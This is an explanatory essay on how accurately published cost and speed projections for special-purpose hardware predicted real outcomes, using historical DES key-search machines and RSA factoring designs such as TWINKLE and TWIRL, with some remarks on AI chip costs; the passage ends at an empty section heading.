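# How reliable are paper projections of specialised computing hardware?

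## What a paper projection claims and how to test one that was never built

Special-purpose hardware means machines and chips whose circuits serve one task or a narrow family of tasks. They give up an ordinary computer's ability to run any program and devote most of their circuitry to the job itself, which can make each unit of work far cheaper. Engineers have built such machines to break ciphers, simulate molecules and run neural networks, and have designed many others that nobody built. A paper projection is a published estimate of a machine's cost, speed or capability, based on a design rather than a working machine.

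People rely on paper projections because building the hardware is expensive. *Hardware Crackers* (Batina, Mentens and colleagues, 2005), a survey of code-breaking machines for the European research network ECRYPT, argues that only a finished machine gives a reliable price for breaking an RSA key. Since building one costs too much, the survey recommends designing the cheapest hardware possible and estimating the price from the design. An AI company that orders a custom chip is in a similar position, because it pays for the design before there is a chip to measure.

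Much of the best evidence comes from attempts to break RSA. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two primes known only to the key's owner, and anyone who can factor that number can break the key. The key's length in bits is the number of binary digits in that number, so a 1,024-bit key contains a number of about 309 decimal digits.

### Cost, speed and capability

A projection usually combines three claims: what the machine will cost, how long it will take to do one task, and whether it can handle that task at the size its designers state. TWIRL, a factoring device that nobody has publicly built, is a typical case. Shamir and Tromer estimate in *On the Cost of Factoring RSA-1024* that a TWIRL machine costing about $10 million could complete the sieving step for a 1,024-bit number in one year. This step searches for numbers with only small prime factors and is the most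 demanding part of the best classical factoring methods.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. Quasimodo, a factoring machine that Carl Pomerance and two colleagues designed in the 1980s, was built, but it never functioned properly, according to *Special-Purpose Cryptanalytic Devices*, an online catalogue compiled by Eran Tromer, one of TWIRL's two designers. Its capability claim therefore failed, whether or not its budget was sound. Daniel Bernstein's 2001 circuit for the matrix step, which solves the large system of equations that follows sieving, had a cost problem. The design lowered the cost in theory as the numbers grew very large, but later analysts found that a naive version would be prohibitively expensive at 1,024 bits. A machine that gave correct answers at the promised price but ran at a tenth of its intended clock rate would fail only the speed claim.

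If a machine is slower than projected, a buyer can often make up the difference by ordering more of them, which turns the speed error into a cost error. Buying more doesn't fix a capability error, because every copy of a chip that doesn't work has the same fault.

### Wafers, processes and one-time costs

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Shamir and Tromer assumed wafers 30 centimetres across at $5,000 each. A wafer normally holds many separate chips, and the maker throws away the faulty ones. If a single chip fills the whole wafer, the maker can't discard only the faulty parts, so the design has to work despite defects.

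The manufacturing process determines how finely a factory can draw circuits. It is named after a length, such as 130 or 90 nanometres, and a smaller number means more circuits fit on the same silicon. Projections depend heavily on the process. Batina and colleagues, for example, give TWIRL's cost for a year's sieving as $10 million at 130 nanometres and $1.1 million at 90.

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip built for one use, and nobody can change its circuits after manufacture. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip that engineers can rewire after they buy it, so it is the usual choice for prototypes. This flexibility takes up silicon. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) reports that, at 90 nanometres, circuits of plain logic needed 35 times as much area on an FPGA as on an ASIC and were roughly three times slower.

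An FPGA saves most of the one-time cost of design, simulation and manufacturing masks, which engineers call non-recurring engineering cost. This can be very different from the unit cost, the price of each further copy. For a 768-bit number, Shamir and Tromer estimated that one $5,000 wafer of TWIRL devices could finish the sieving in 95 days, but the one-time cost would still be $10 million to $20 million. The prize for factoring such a number was $50,000, which would have covered ten wafers but not the one-time cost.

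The one-time cost has grown much larger for AI chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an estimate of $500 million for designing OpenAI's first chip. According to a Reuters report relayed by Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, taping out a chip (sending the finished design to the factory) costs tens of millions of dollars, takes about six months, and must be repeated if the chip fails. OpenAI has since said that its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that it believes no comparable ASIC has been faster. This is the company's own account, and it covers the schedule but not performance per dollar.

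### When only part of the work gets faster

A special-purpose chip rarely does the whole job. Supporting computers, ordinary machines that prepare its input and process its output, do the rest at their old speed. Suppose the job used to take one hour, and the chip speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The untouched part still takes 1 − p hours and the accelerated part shrinks to p/s hours, so the overall speed-up is

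1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Batina and colleagues report that sieving took roughly 80% of the computing time in the factoring records up to 2005, all of which were set on general-purpose computers. With a device that sieves 1,000 times faster, a factorisation that took one hour would take 0.2 + 0.0008 hours, which is 4.98 times faster. An infinitely fast siever would make it only 5 times faster. In general, if the accelerated step takes a fraction p of the original time, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) points out that a similar limit applies to energy savings.

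Getting past the ceiling requires speeding up the rest of the job as well. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general version, in which each part of the job has its own share and its own speed-up. If a second device made the other 20% of the factoring work ten times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from about 5 to about 48. This is one reason designers tried to speed up the matrix step as well as the sieving.

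The formula is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, although his paper has no equations. Amdahl (1967) observed that data housekeeping had accounted for 40% of executed instructions for about ten years. He thought that share might halve in a dedicated special-purpose setting but was unlikely to fall to a third of its level. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the gain to between five and seven times.

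All this treats p as fixed, but *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) argues that in AI it changes. Some stages of the work stop benefiting from more computation while others continue to benefit. In Lu's model, if a share S of the workload continues to benefit, dedicated circuits must be at least 1/(1 − S) times as efficient as programmable ones to justify any share of the hardware budget, or ten times as efficient when S = 0.9. A chip designer who measures p on this year's workload may therefore be projecting performance on a workload that will have changed by the time the chip arrives.

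### Dollar-days and the optimism factor

Comparing a cheap, slow machine with an expensive, fast one requires a common unit. The cryptographer Lenstra, in the 2004 handbook chapter *Key Lengths*, uses dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it needs for one task. A 1980 estimate for breaking the DES cipher assumed a $50 million machine running for two days, or 100 million dollar-days. Michael Wiener points out in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* that every component counts for the full running time, including idle memory.

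The unit makes sense only if the work divides freely, so that half the money buys a machine that takes twice as long. Key search scales this way, but a machine that needs an entire wafer, or thousands of parts in constant communication, does so only above some minimum size. Lenstra's measure also leaves out the one-time design cost, and a bare equipment price leaves out electricity. Batina and colleagues include $40 million for power in their total of about $200 million for SHARK, a rival factoring design.

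The optimism factor is the projected performance per dollar divided by the performance per dollar later achieved. For a fixed task, it equals the achieved dollar-days divided by the projected dollar-days. If engineers project 2 million dollar-days and the real machine needs 6 million, the optimism factor is 3.

This calculation can be badly misleading if the machine was built years after the projection. Lenstra's rule of thumb is that the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months as hardware improves, so it falls by a factor of 16 over six years. If the machine in the example appeared six years late, on newer chips, it would need only 375,000 dollar-days. The raw optimism factor would be 0.19, and a projection that was three times too optimistic would look far too pessimistic. A fair comparison has to use the same manufacturing process or correct for the difference.

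Price estimates also vary, even for machines that exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a DES cracker in 1998. Bernstein, in *The notion of computation cost*, prices it at $130,000, and Shamir and Tromer price it at $210,000. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, so an optimism factor of 1.5 may reflect only a difference in how costs were counted.

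### Four tests for a machine nobody built

An unbuilt machine has no achieved performance to put into the ratio. Four kinds of indirect evidence remain.

The cheapest test is re-analysis by other experts, which does not require making a chip. They can redo the arithmetic, look for parts that the designers forgot and check whether the algorithm works on awkward inputs. In 2002 Lenstra, Shamir, Tromer and Jim Tomlinson found the cost problem in Bernstein's circuit by working through his abstract design in concrete terms, and then proposed a more efficient design. Three years later a group that included Tromer found cases in which the routing method in that newer design and a variant failed, and suggested a repair.

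But re-analysts make assumptions too. The 2002 paper estimated that sieving for a 1,024-bit number would take at least 30 million ordinary computers a year. Bernstein objected that this assumed ordinary computers were the cheapest way to do the work, even though the chip-design literature already had many examples of operations at vastly lower cost. The dispute was about the baseline, meaning the existing machine and method that a new design is compared with. There were also few reviewers, and several had competing designs of their own. And calculation can't settle questions about manufacturing, which can only be answered by trying to make the chips. Batina and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could make working chips as large as TWIRL's, whereas Shamir and Tromer had described spare units and ways of routing around faults.

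A partial prototype, usually built on FPGAs, shows whether the logic gives correct answers and how fast one piece runs. Its value as evidence about the whole machine depends on which piece the engineers chose. SHARK's designers and a colleague built a unit for one of its subtasks, factoring medium-sized numbers, and measured its two phases at 0.9 and 1.9 seconds. The full machine would need about 3.7 million such units. Batina and colleagues considered a different part most critical, a network that carries data between 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. CAIRN 2, an FPGA sieving machine by three Japanese researchers, went further and completed the sieving for a 423-bit number of a special form in 30 days. Its builders claimed that memory would not prevent the approach from scaling to 768 bits, but according to Tromer's catalogue they did not analyse the speed. CAIRN 2 therefore provides evidence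 of capability but very little evidence about cost.

Sometimes another team later builds a machine for the same task. This is the strongest evidence of the four, because the machine's actual cost and running time are known. It shows that the task is feasible at about that cost, but seldom that the earlier design would have worked, since the later machine normally has newer chips and a different layout. The DES cracker, for instance, came five years after Michael Wiener's design for a $1 million machine and cost a fraction of that sum. Failures are also ambiguous. Quasimodo may have failed because of its design or because of problems in building it.

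The last check is how general-purpose computers developed in the meantime. This helps show whether the machine would have been worth having, but hardly whether it would have worked. In 1983 three engineers described a factoring computer that was to run ten times faster than existing general-purpose machines. If ordinary computers double their performance per dollar every 18 months, that lead lasts about five years, and any delay in construction shortens it. Quasimodo lost its purpose this way before it mattered much whether it could be repaired. Bernstein raised a further possibility at a 2005 workshop. If ordinary computers themselves became meshes of thousands of small processors, they would take over much of the advantage of special hardware.

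### Why the unbuilt designs are a skewed sample

An optimism factor measured on machines that were built may not apply to those that weren't, because the unbuilt designs are not a random sample. Among the modern sieving devices in Tromer's catalogue, CAIRN 2 is the only one he lists as built.

Some designs were never built because people who examined them closely thought they were bad. Projections for machines that were built exclude these designs, so they will tend to understate how optimistic the average projection is. Other designs were never built because ordinary computers caught up or the cipher they were meant to attack fell out of use. Their not being built is almost no evidence of whether the engineering was sound.

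Tromer's catalogue covers only the open literature, so it would miss any machine built in secret. Batina and colleagues call the DES cracker the first "unclassified" hardware for the purpose, which leaves open the possibility of earlier classified machines. During the Second World War Britain built over 200 Bombes, machines for breaking the Enigma cipher, and an outsider counting published machines in 1944 would have missed them all. Shamir and Tromer wrote that they could not easily identify any specific obstacle that would stop a well-funded organisation from factoring 1,024-bit numbers within a few years. If an agency did build such a device, the public record wrongly counts one of the field's successes as never built.

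Secrecy therefore hides good projections, while the filter against bad designs keeps the worst ones from producing a measurable failure. These biases run in opposite directions, and no public data exists to estimate their relative size. An optimism factor from built machines is a reasonable lower bound for unbuilt ones only if one assumes that secret successes were few.

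## Machines to search for DES keys, 1977 to 2006

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. It scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks using a secret 56-bit key. Someone who has one block of the original text and its scrambled version can find the key by brute force, encrypting the known text under one key after another until the output matches. There are 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion, and a search has to try half of them on average.

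Few hardware tasks are easier to project than a search for DES keys. It needs no mathematical discovery, because the machine just runs the published cipher. Each chip can search its own range of keys without communicating with the others, so a machine with N chips that each test r keys a second takes 2^55/(N × r) seconds on average. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that twice the hardware finds the key in half the time. Dollar-days are therefore an unusually suitable measure for this task.

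### The $20 million machine and its critics

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought the DES key was too short, and they designed a machine to show why. Diffie presented it in August 1976 at a workshop held by the National Bureau of Standards, the agency proposing the cipher. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records their claim that a million chips at about $10 each, each testing one key per microsecond, would find a key in 10 hours on average and 20 at most. The machine would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 per key found, and Diffie and Hellman expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

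The arithmetic is right, since a million chips each testing a million keys a second would search 2^55 keys in almost exactly 10 hours. Diffie and Hellman published the design the following year in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977). Later accounts usually put its expected search time at half a day, which gives 10 million dollar-days, compared with 8.3 million using the workshop's 10 hours.

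The engineers at the workshop priced a million-chip machine of their own. It would take 19.8 hours to try every key, the same as Diffie and Hellman's, but would cost $72 million. They didn't think anyone could have it running before 1990, and they gave it a 10–20% chance of success. The estimate comes to about 30 million dollar-days.

The price of a chip accounts for $40 million of the $52 million gap, because the workshop's design allowed $50 per chip where Diffie and Hellman had allowed $10. Durrell Hillis of Motorola thought chips in a single order of a million would cost closer to $100 each. The participants agreed that $10 chips were possible in large volumes, but the ones they had in mind took 40 or 160 microseconds to test a key. Testing a key in one microsecond required a more expensive process, silicon on sapphire, and Hillis thought only RCA could supply that many such chips, perhaps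 four or five years later. The workshop's engineers also estimated that the machine would need 12 megawatts, including cooling, where Diffie had estimated 400 kilowatts.

The objections were not entirely consistent. A second group at the same workshop forecast, with 80% confidence, that by about 1986 a chip twice as fast as Diffie and Hellman's would cost $10 in quantity. At that price, the $72 million machine would have cost about $32 million, and it would have needed only half as many chips.

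Nobody publicly built either machine, so the dispute has to be judged by what came later. The critics look right about timing. In 1987 manufacturers were still developing chips that did 512,000 DES encryptions a second, about half the speed that Diffie and Hellman had assumed a decade earlier (although a chip for encrypting traffic spends time moving data that a search chip doesn't). A more detailed design from the mid-1980s, by an engineer named Hoornaert, was to cost $1 million and take at most four weeks. That is 14 million dollar-days on average, more than the 1977 figure despite years of progress in chips. Lenstra also cites a 1980 estimate of 100 million dollar-days, ten times the 1977 figure.

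### Wiener's chip

The next major projection, Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), was far more detailed. Wiener complained that earlier estimates suffered from incomplete designs and guesses about future technology, so he designed his chip down to the individual logic gates, using a mature 0.8-micron process.

DES encrypts a block in 16 rounds. Wiener designed a chip with a separate circuit for each round and passed keys from one circuit to the next, so that 16 keys were in progress at once and one finished every clock cycle. At 50 MHz the chip tested 50 million keys a second. It needed little input or output beyond a starting point and an occasional check for a match. Wiener worked out the chip's area and priced it at $10.50 in volumes of at least 10,000.

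He then designed the boards and cabinets. A frame of 5,760 chips would cost $100,000. Ten frames, costing $1 million, would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, which is 146,000 dollar-days. Development would take three people about ten months and cost another $500,000. He estimated one failure for every 270 keys found.

Other designers of the time were much less optimistic. By Wiener's account, Garon and Outerbridge's estimates implied that a $1 million machine would need 9 days in 1995 and 43 hours in 2000. A million dollars' worth of a fast gallium-arsenide chip presented in 1992 would need 8 days. The projections available in 1993 differed by a factor of more than 50, and Wiener's was the most optimistic.

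Wiener's figure also provides a check on the 1977 estimate. If costs halved every 18 months, 10 million dollar-days in 1977 should have fallen to about 6,000 by 1993. Wiener's design needed 24 times that. If costs halved only every two years, it needed about 4 times the expected amount. At either rate, the 1977 estimate looks too low. The 1980 estimate is closer. Halving it every 18 months gives about 250,000 dollar-days in 1993, within a factor of two of Wiener's design.

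Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four colleagues published a report on key lengths in 1996. They assumed a $10 custom chip testing 200 million keys a second and concluded that $10 million would buy a machine that found a DES key in 6 minutes, which is 42,000 dollar-days. If all the money went on chips, the search would take 3 minutes, but their FPGA figures double the chip price to cover mounting, and they seem to have done the same here. They also estimated that $10,000 worth of FPGA chips would need a year and a half, and predicted that in ten years the same sum would be enough to find a key in less than a week.

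A year later Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, cut his own estimate to 35 minutes for $1 million, or 24,000 dollar-days. He extrapolated from his old design, reasoning that four copies of the circuit would now fit on the same silicon and that the clock could rise from 50 to 75 MHz, for a sixfold gain. He called this kind of estimate a poor substitute for the design work he had done in 1993. He also warned that, with one-time costs of up to half a million dollars, the cheaper versions in his table made little sense unless several customers shared the design.

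### Two working machines

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built one of those cheaper versions in 1998 for a political purpose, to show what custom chips could do for a small sum. In June 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, had told a House committee that his bureau had neither the technology nor the brute-force capability to break encrypted messages. William Crowell of the National Security Agency had cited a search that took 78,000 computers 96 days.

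EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book about the project, describes the machine's design. Each search unit tested 2.5 million keys a second. Each chip held 24 units, so the 1,536 chips held 36,864 in total. Together they would test 92 billion keys a second and find a key in 4.5 days on average. The budget was $210,000, of which $80,000 paid for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the software, and the cabinets came from old Sun workstations.

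These are planning figures from before EFF had assembled the whole machine. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes the measured run. In July 1998 the machine took 56 hours to find the key in a contest run by the company RSA Laboratories. It started with 35,868 units on 26 boards and finished with 37,050 on 27, averaging 88.8 billion keys a second. The design had called for only 24 boards. If all 27 were full, they held 41,472 units, so about a tenth were not working. EFF also reported that manufacturing defects in this batch of chips made the machine up to three times slower on some problems.

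A cost comparison should use the average search time, which is 4.7 days at the measured rate, rather than the 56 hours, because the key happened to lie in the first quarter of the range searched. The final cost was "well under $250,000", so the machine needed between 945,000 dollar-days, based on the planning figures, and about 1.17 million, based on the measured speed and a price of $250,000.

COPACOBANA followed in 2006. It used 120 low-cost FPGAs instead of custom chips and could be built for less than $10,000. It found a DES key in just under nine days on average, though Pospíšil and Novotný later gave 6.4 days in *Lightweight Cipher Resistivity against Brute-Force Attack*. Its cost multiplied by its average search time was therefore at most 90,000 dollar-days. Blaze and colleagues had predicted almost exactly this performance for the same money ten years earlier. Their forecast is the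 most accurate DES forecast that anyone has been able to check.

| Year | Design or machine | Price | Average search | Dollar-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Workshop's counter-estimate, for 1990 | $72 million | 9.9 hours | 30 million |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million |
| 1993 | Wiener | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 |
| 1996 | Blaze and colleagues, custom chips | $10 million | 6 minutes | 42,000 |
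| 1997 | Wiener, update | $1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| 1998 | EFF machine (built) | $210,000 | 4.5 days | 945,000 |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA (built) | under $10,000 | under 9 days | under 90,000 |

### Where the factor of 39 came from

The 1998 machine needed about 6 times as many dollar-days as Wiener's 1993 design and 39 times as many as his 1997 update. The factor of 39 is the fairer optimism factor, because the update is based on chips of roughly the same date as EFF's. Using the higher cost and the measured speed raises the two ratios to 8 and 48.

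The factor of 39 splits into three parts. One is design cost, which EFF's budget includes and Wiener's price leaves out. Counting only the machine's $130,000 of materials gives about 585,000 dollar-days, so design cost explains a factor of 1.6. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, an account from the chip's designers, instead attributes most of the expense to one-time research and design. But if "most" means a little over half of $250,000, the hardware still cost nearly $125,000 and the result barely changes.

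Another part is the cost of each installed chip. EFF spent about $85 per chip on materials, including boards, cabinets and power supplies. Wiener's $1 million would have bought 57,600 installed chips, at about $17 each. EFF's cost per chip was 4.9 times as high, probably in large part because its suppliers made chips in batches of a few thousand, while Wiener's price assumed at least 10,000.

The remaining factor of 5 comes from the speed of the chip. EFF's tested 60 million keys a second, and Wiener's updated one would have tested 300 million. EFF's 1998 chip was only slightly faster than the one Wiener had designed in 1993. It ran at 40 MHz, though EFF noted that processors of the time could exceed 300 MHz. It is hard to tell how much of this gap came from an older manufacturing process and how much from a cheap design. EFF wrote that it could have had denser, faster or cheaper chips if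 it had been willing to spend more on design, and that a bigger customer could demand a more modern process. A little of the silicon was also used to recognise likely plaintext when the attacker doesn't know the original message. Wiener put the cost of that feature at 10 to 20% of the chip's price.

So most of the gap seems to come from building a small machine once. Wiener's price may still have been too low, since nobody publicly built the $1 million version and some of the 39-fold gap may be ordinary optimism. COPACOBANA gives a rough check because it used stock chips and so avoided the one-off penalty. Wiener's 1997 estimate of 24,000 dollar-days, halved every 18 months, falls to about 380 by 2006. Kuon and Rose found that FPGAs needed 35 times the area of custom chips and ran at a third of the speed, which suggests that an FPGA does about a hundredth as much work on the same area of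 silicon. A comparable FPGA machine should then need about 40,000 dollar-days, and COPACOBANA needed between 64,000 and 90,000. This calculation treats area as a stand-in for price and uses a rule of thumb for the halving time, but the result is hard to reconcile with a design that was underpriced by a factor of 39.

At least one projection was too pessimistic. By Garon and Outerbridge's figures, a machine in 2000 would have needed 1.8 million dollar-days to find a DES key. EFF's machine needed about half that in 1998.

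### Why the machines worked anyway

The claim that special hardware could find a DES key in hours or days, at a price an organisation could pay, proved correct despite errors that would have ruined many other projects.

Part of the reason is that the chips don't depend on each other. When a tenth of EFF's search units were missing, the machine lost about a tenth of its speed, and the team made up for it by plugging in more boards. In a machine whose chips must constantly exchange data, one bad connection can stall the rest of the machine. Designers of factoring devices later cited the DES machine as a precedent, but it is a precedent only for the easier case, in which the chips work independently.

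The fast hardware also did almost all of the work, so Amdahl's law did not limit the speedup. EFF's chips rejected nearly all the wrong keys and left the few doubtful ones to an ordinary PC, and the designers kept the search time lost to false alarms below 1%.

Custom chips also had a very large advantage over ordinary computers. By Blaze and colleagues' figures, a custom chip tested more than a million times as many keys per dollar as a PC. With an advantage that large, a designer can be wrong by a factor of 39 and still be right that the machine is worth building. The officials who testified in 1997 used the wrong baseline. They counted how many general-purpose computers the search would take, which was irrelevant once EFF built a machine from custom chips.

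The people who published these estimates also had little reason to avoid underestimating the cost. Most of them wanted to know how long a key should be, and for that purpose it is safer to assume that the attacker's machine is cheap. Each extra bit of key doubles the search, so a little over five extra bits offset a 39-fold error in cost. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, 34 more than DES had.

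## TWINKLE, the optical factoring device of 1999

Factoring a large number takes several different steps, unlike searching for a DES key. In 1999 Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, one of the inventors of RSA, designed a device to speed up the longest step. He called it TWINKLE, for The Weizmann Institute Key Locating Engine. It would do its arithmetic with blinking lights.

### The sieving step on a small number

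Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, shows how the method works on the number 2041. Take the whole numbers just above its square root, starting with 46, square each one and subtract 2041. The results are 75, 168, 263, 360, 459 and 560. Four of them have no prime factor larger than 7:

- 75 = 3 × 5²
- 168 = 2³ × 3 × 7
- 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5
- 560 = 2⁴ × 5 × 7

Every prime factor appears an even number of times across the four numbers, so their product is a perfect square, 50,400². The four came from 46, 47, 49 and 51, and (46 × 47 × 49 × 51)² leaves the same remainder as 50,400² when divided by 2041. Without squaring, 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 leaves 311 and 50,400 leaves 1416. So 2041 divides (1416 − 311) × (1416 + 311), or 1105 × 1727. It divides neither number alone, so each must share a prime factor with it. These factors are 13 for 1105 and 157 for 1727, and 13 × 157 = 2041.

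Numbers with only small prime factors are called smooth. Finding them is the sieving step, and choosing which ones to multiply together is the matrix step. Most candidates in this example are smooth, but smooth candidates are extremely rare when the number to be factored has 150 digits.

Dividing every candidate by every small prime would be very slow. A sieve avoids this because each prime divides the candidates at regular intervals. For example, 5 divides x² − 2041 when x is 46, 51, 56 and so on, and also when x is 49, 54, 59 and so on. The program keeps a counter for each candidate. For each prime, it works out the starting points, moves through the counters in steps of that prime, and adds the prime's logarithm to each counter it lands on. If a counter ends up close to the logarithm of its candidate, the candidate is identified as smooth. The primes 2, 5 and 7 all add to the counter for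 560, but none of the small primes add to the counter for 263.

A typical PC program of the late 1990s used 100 million counters and 200,000 primes, and one pass took 5 to 10 seconds. The program then switched to a new polynomial, a formula like x² − 2041, and began another pass. Pomerance devised this method, the quadratic sieve, in 1981. The later number field sieve looks for smooth values of two polynomials at once and is faster for large numbers.

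### One light for each prime

An ordinary sieve assigns each candidate a place in memory and processes the primes one at a time. *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWINKLE Device* (Shamir, 1999) proposed the reverse, assigning each prime its own place on a wafer and processing the candidates one per clock tick.

TWINKLE was to be a closed cylinder 6 inches wide and 10 inches tall. The design put 100,000 cells on a wafer at the bottom, made of gallium arsenide, which is faster and more expensive than silicon. Each cell held a prime, counters and a light-emitting diode (LED), which flashed for one tick whenever the prime divided the current candidate. The LEDs for larger primes shone more brightly, in proportion to the primes' logarithms. A detector at the top measured the total light. When the total passed a threshold, a PC noted the time, worked out which candidate that tick represented and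 checked the candidate by division. In the example, the LEDs for 2, 5 and 7 would flash together on the tick for 560, and none would flash on the tick for 263.

The 100,000 cells could cover the first 200,000 primes because about half of all primes, such as 11 in the example, never divide any candidate. Each remaining prime has two starting points, so its cell needed two counters.

Shamir projected a clock rate of 10 GHz, which would let the device check 100 million candidates in 0.01 seconds, 500 to 1,000 times faster than a PC. A prototype might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but each further device would cost about $5,000, roughly the price of a powerful PC. He expected the device to make it possible to factor numbers 100 to 200 bits longer than the 465-bit record of the time. That would make 512-bit keys, which by his figure protected 95% of internet commerce, very vulnerable.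 He conceded that his estimates might be off by a small factor, but he believed the design was realistic and that "someone will try it out in the near future".

Parts of the design could tolerate a lot of imprecision and some defects. The brightness of the LEDs could vary by 20% or more, since a smooth candidate would produce a peak about ten times higher than the background. If the threshold was a little low, the PC could discard the false alarms. The cells worked independently, like the chips in EFF's DES machine, so a wafer with a fifth of its cells dead would still be usable. Shamir also proposed keeping the 100,000 cells in step at 10 GHz by sending the clock signal as flashes of light instead of through wires.

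The previous projection of this kind was for Quasimodo, a machine that never worked. In *A Pipeline Architecture for Factoring Large Integers with the Quadratic Sieve Algorithm*, Pomerance, Smith and Tuler (1988) expected it to cost about $50,000 and to factor 100-digit numbers in two weeks. They calculated that $10 million worth of these machines would factor a 144-digit number in a year, while $10 million worth of workstations would factor a 126-digit number in the same time.

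### RSA Laboratories' assessment

The company that sold RSA encryption had an interest in the matter, and its research arm published an analysis in May 1999, within days of the announcement. Silverman (1999), in *An Analysis of Shamir's Factoring Device*, thought the device was practical and could be built after some engineering work. RSA's *Questions and Answers* (1999) took the same view. The security writer Bruce Schneier was more cautious. In *Israeli scientist reports discovery of advance in code breaking* (1999), he pointed out that Shamir had presented a sketch, not blueprints, and that considerable engineering problems remained, though none seemed impossible.

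Silverman's main criticism was that TWINKLE would not speed up the matrix step. In the 465-bit record, about 200 computers had sieved for four weeks, and a Cray supercomputer had then spent about 100 hours on the matrix. Silverman calculated that seven TWINKLE devices would do the sieving in six days. The matrix would still take four days, so the total would fall from 33 days to 10, a speedup of 3.3 times. Even if sieving took no time, the speedup would be only 8 times.

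He estimated that 15 to 20 devices would need 9 to 10 weeks for a 512-bit key. A 768-bit key would need about 1,200 redesigned devices, and the sieving alone would take 6,000 months. He concluded that TWINKLE was no threat to 768-bit keys until someone had built it and solved the matrix problem.

These are waiting times, so they overstate how much the matrix step contributed to the cost. Silverman noted that the matrix took only a tiny fraction of the total computing hours. An attacker willing to wait four more days would still have saved most of the cost of sieving. Silverman's estimates also allowed no time for the PCs that would have to feed data to the devices, and those turned out to matter much more.

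### Nine PCs for every device

*Analysis and Optimization of the TWINKLE Factoring Device* (Lenstra and Shamir, 2000) adds the PCs to the calculation. Shamir had invented the device, so the paper was not an independent review. But nearly all the problems it reports come from the work done by the PCs, for which Lenstra and Shamir had timings from real programs on a 450 MHz Pentium II. The device's own speed was still a projection, and they wrote that its feasibility, performance and cost were open to debate.

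They began with 384-bit numbers, because people had factored many numbers of that size and the best settings were well known. Before each pass, a PC must spend 0.09 seconds preparing a new polynomial and working out the starting points for every prime. When a PC does the whole job with TWINKLE's settings, this preparation is only 0.6% of the work, too little to be worth speeding up. But a 10 GHz TWINKLE device finishes its pass in 0.01 seconds, so nine PCs have to prepare polynomials in parallel to keep it running continuously.

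With nine PCs behind it, the device would finish the sieving in 11 hours. One PC running the quadratic sieve with the same settings would need about 14 months, which is more than 900 times as long. Shamir's original claim therefore holds up on its own terms. It shrinks once the PC is allowed its best methods and the supporting computers are counted:

- With settings that suit a PC, one PC needs 9 months. The gain is about 590.
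- The nine supporting PCs could do the job themselves in about a month. The gain over them is about 65.
- With the number field sieve, one PC needs only about 2 months, so nine would need less than a week. The gain is about 15.

Lenstra and Shamir also considered a device running at 1 GHz. Each pass would take 0.1 seconds, so a single PC could keep up with it. The job would take 110 hours, compared with 9 months on that PC alone, a speedup of 59. A clock ten times slower gave almost the same speedup, because the supporting PCs were the bottleneck. They acknowledged that the speedup of about 60 applied only to the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve needs two months on one PC, and the 1 GHz device is about 13 times faster than that.

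None of these ratios includes the price of the device. If it cost as much as a PC, as Shamir's first paper suggested, the 1 GHz device and its PC would cost twice as much as the PC alone, and the gain per dollar would be about 6.5. At 10 GHz, the device would add only a ninth to the cost of the nine PCs, and the gain per dollar would be about 13. The faster clock would therefore double the gain per dollar, even though it hardly changed the ratio that Lenstra and Shamir reported.

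### Clock rate and heat

The weak dependence on clock rate was convenient, because hardware designers had doubted that the device could run at 10 GHz. Lenstra and Shamir accepted that this rate was the limit of gallium arsenide technology and called it "ambitious and speculative". Manufacturers could make a single laser diode that switched that fast, at great cost, but it wasn't clear that anyone could mass-produce whole wafers of such parts. Lenstra and Shamir thought 1 GHz was reasonable for a device built in 2000 and expected rates close to 10 GHz in another five to ten years.

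Several experienced designers had also warned that the wafer would use so much power that it might melt. Power use rises in proportion to the clock rate, so running at 1 GHz would cut it tenfold. Almost all the power went into the counters. The LEDs used little, since at most a few hundred could be lit at once. In the original design each counter had 27 bits, and each bit changed on every second tick on average, so each counter made more than 13 changes per tick.

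Lenstra and Shamir replaced these with ordinary binary counters, in which the last bit changes on every tick, the next on every second tick, the next on every fourth, and so on. On average, fewer than two bits change per tick, however long the counter. But a carry takes several ticks to travel along the counter, so two cells that should flash together might flash almost a full tick apart. Lenstra and Shamir therefore let a cell flash only when one of its low-order bits, whose timing was more precise, also had the right value.

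They also proposed placing a lens inside the cylinder to equalise the distance that light travelled to and from every cell, and adding a second light. When the detector registered a bright tick, this light would trigger the cells that had just flashed to report their primes. The PC would then divide by about 50 known primes instead of trying 100,000.

All this made the device easier to build, at least on paper. None of it reduced the work of preparing polynomials and starting points.

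### Less gain on larger numbers

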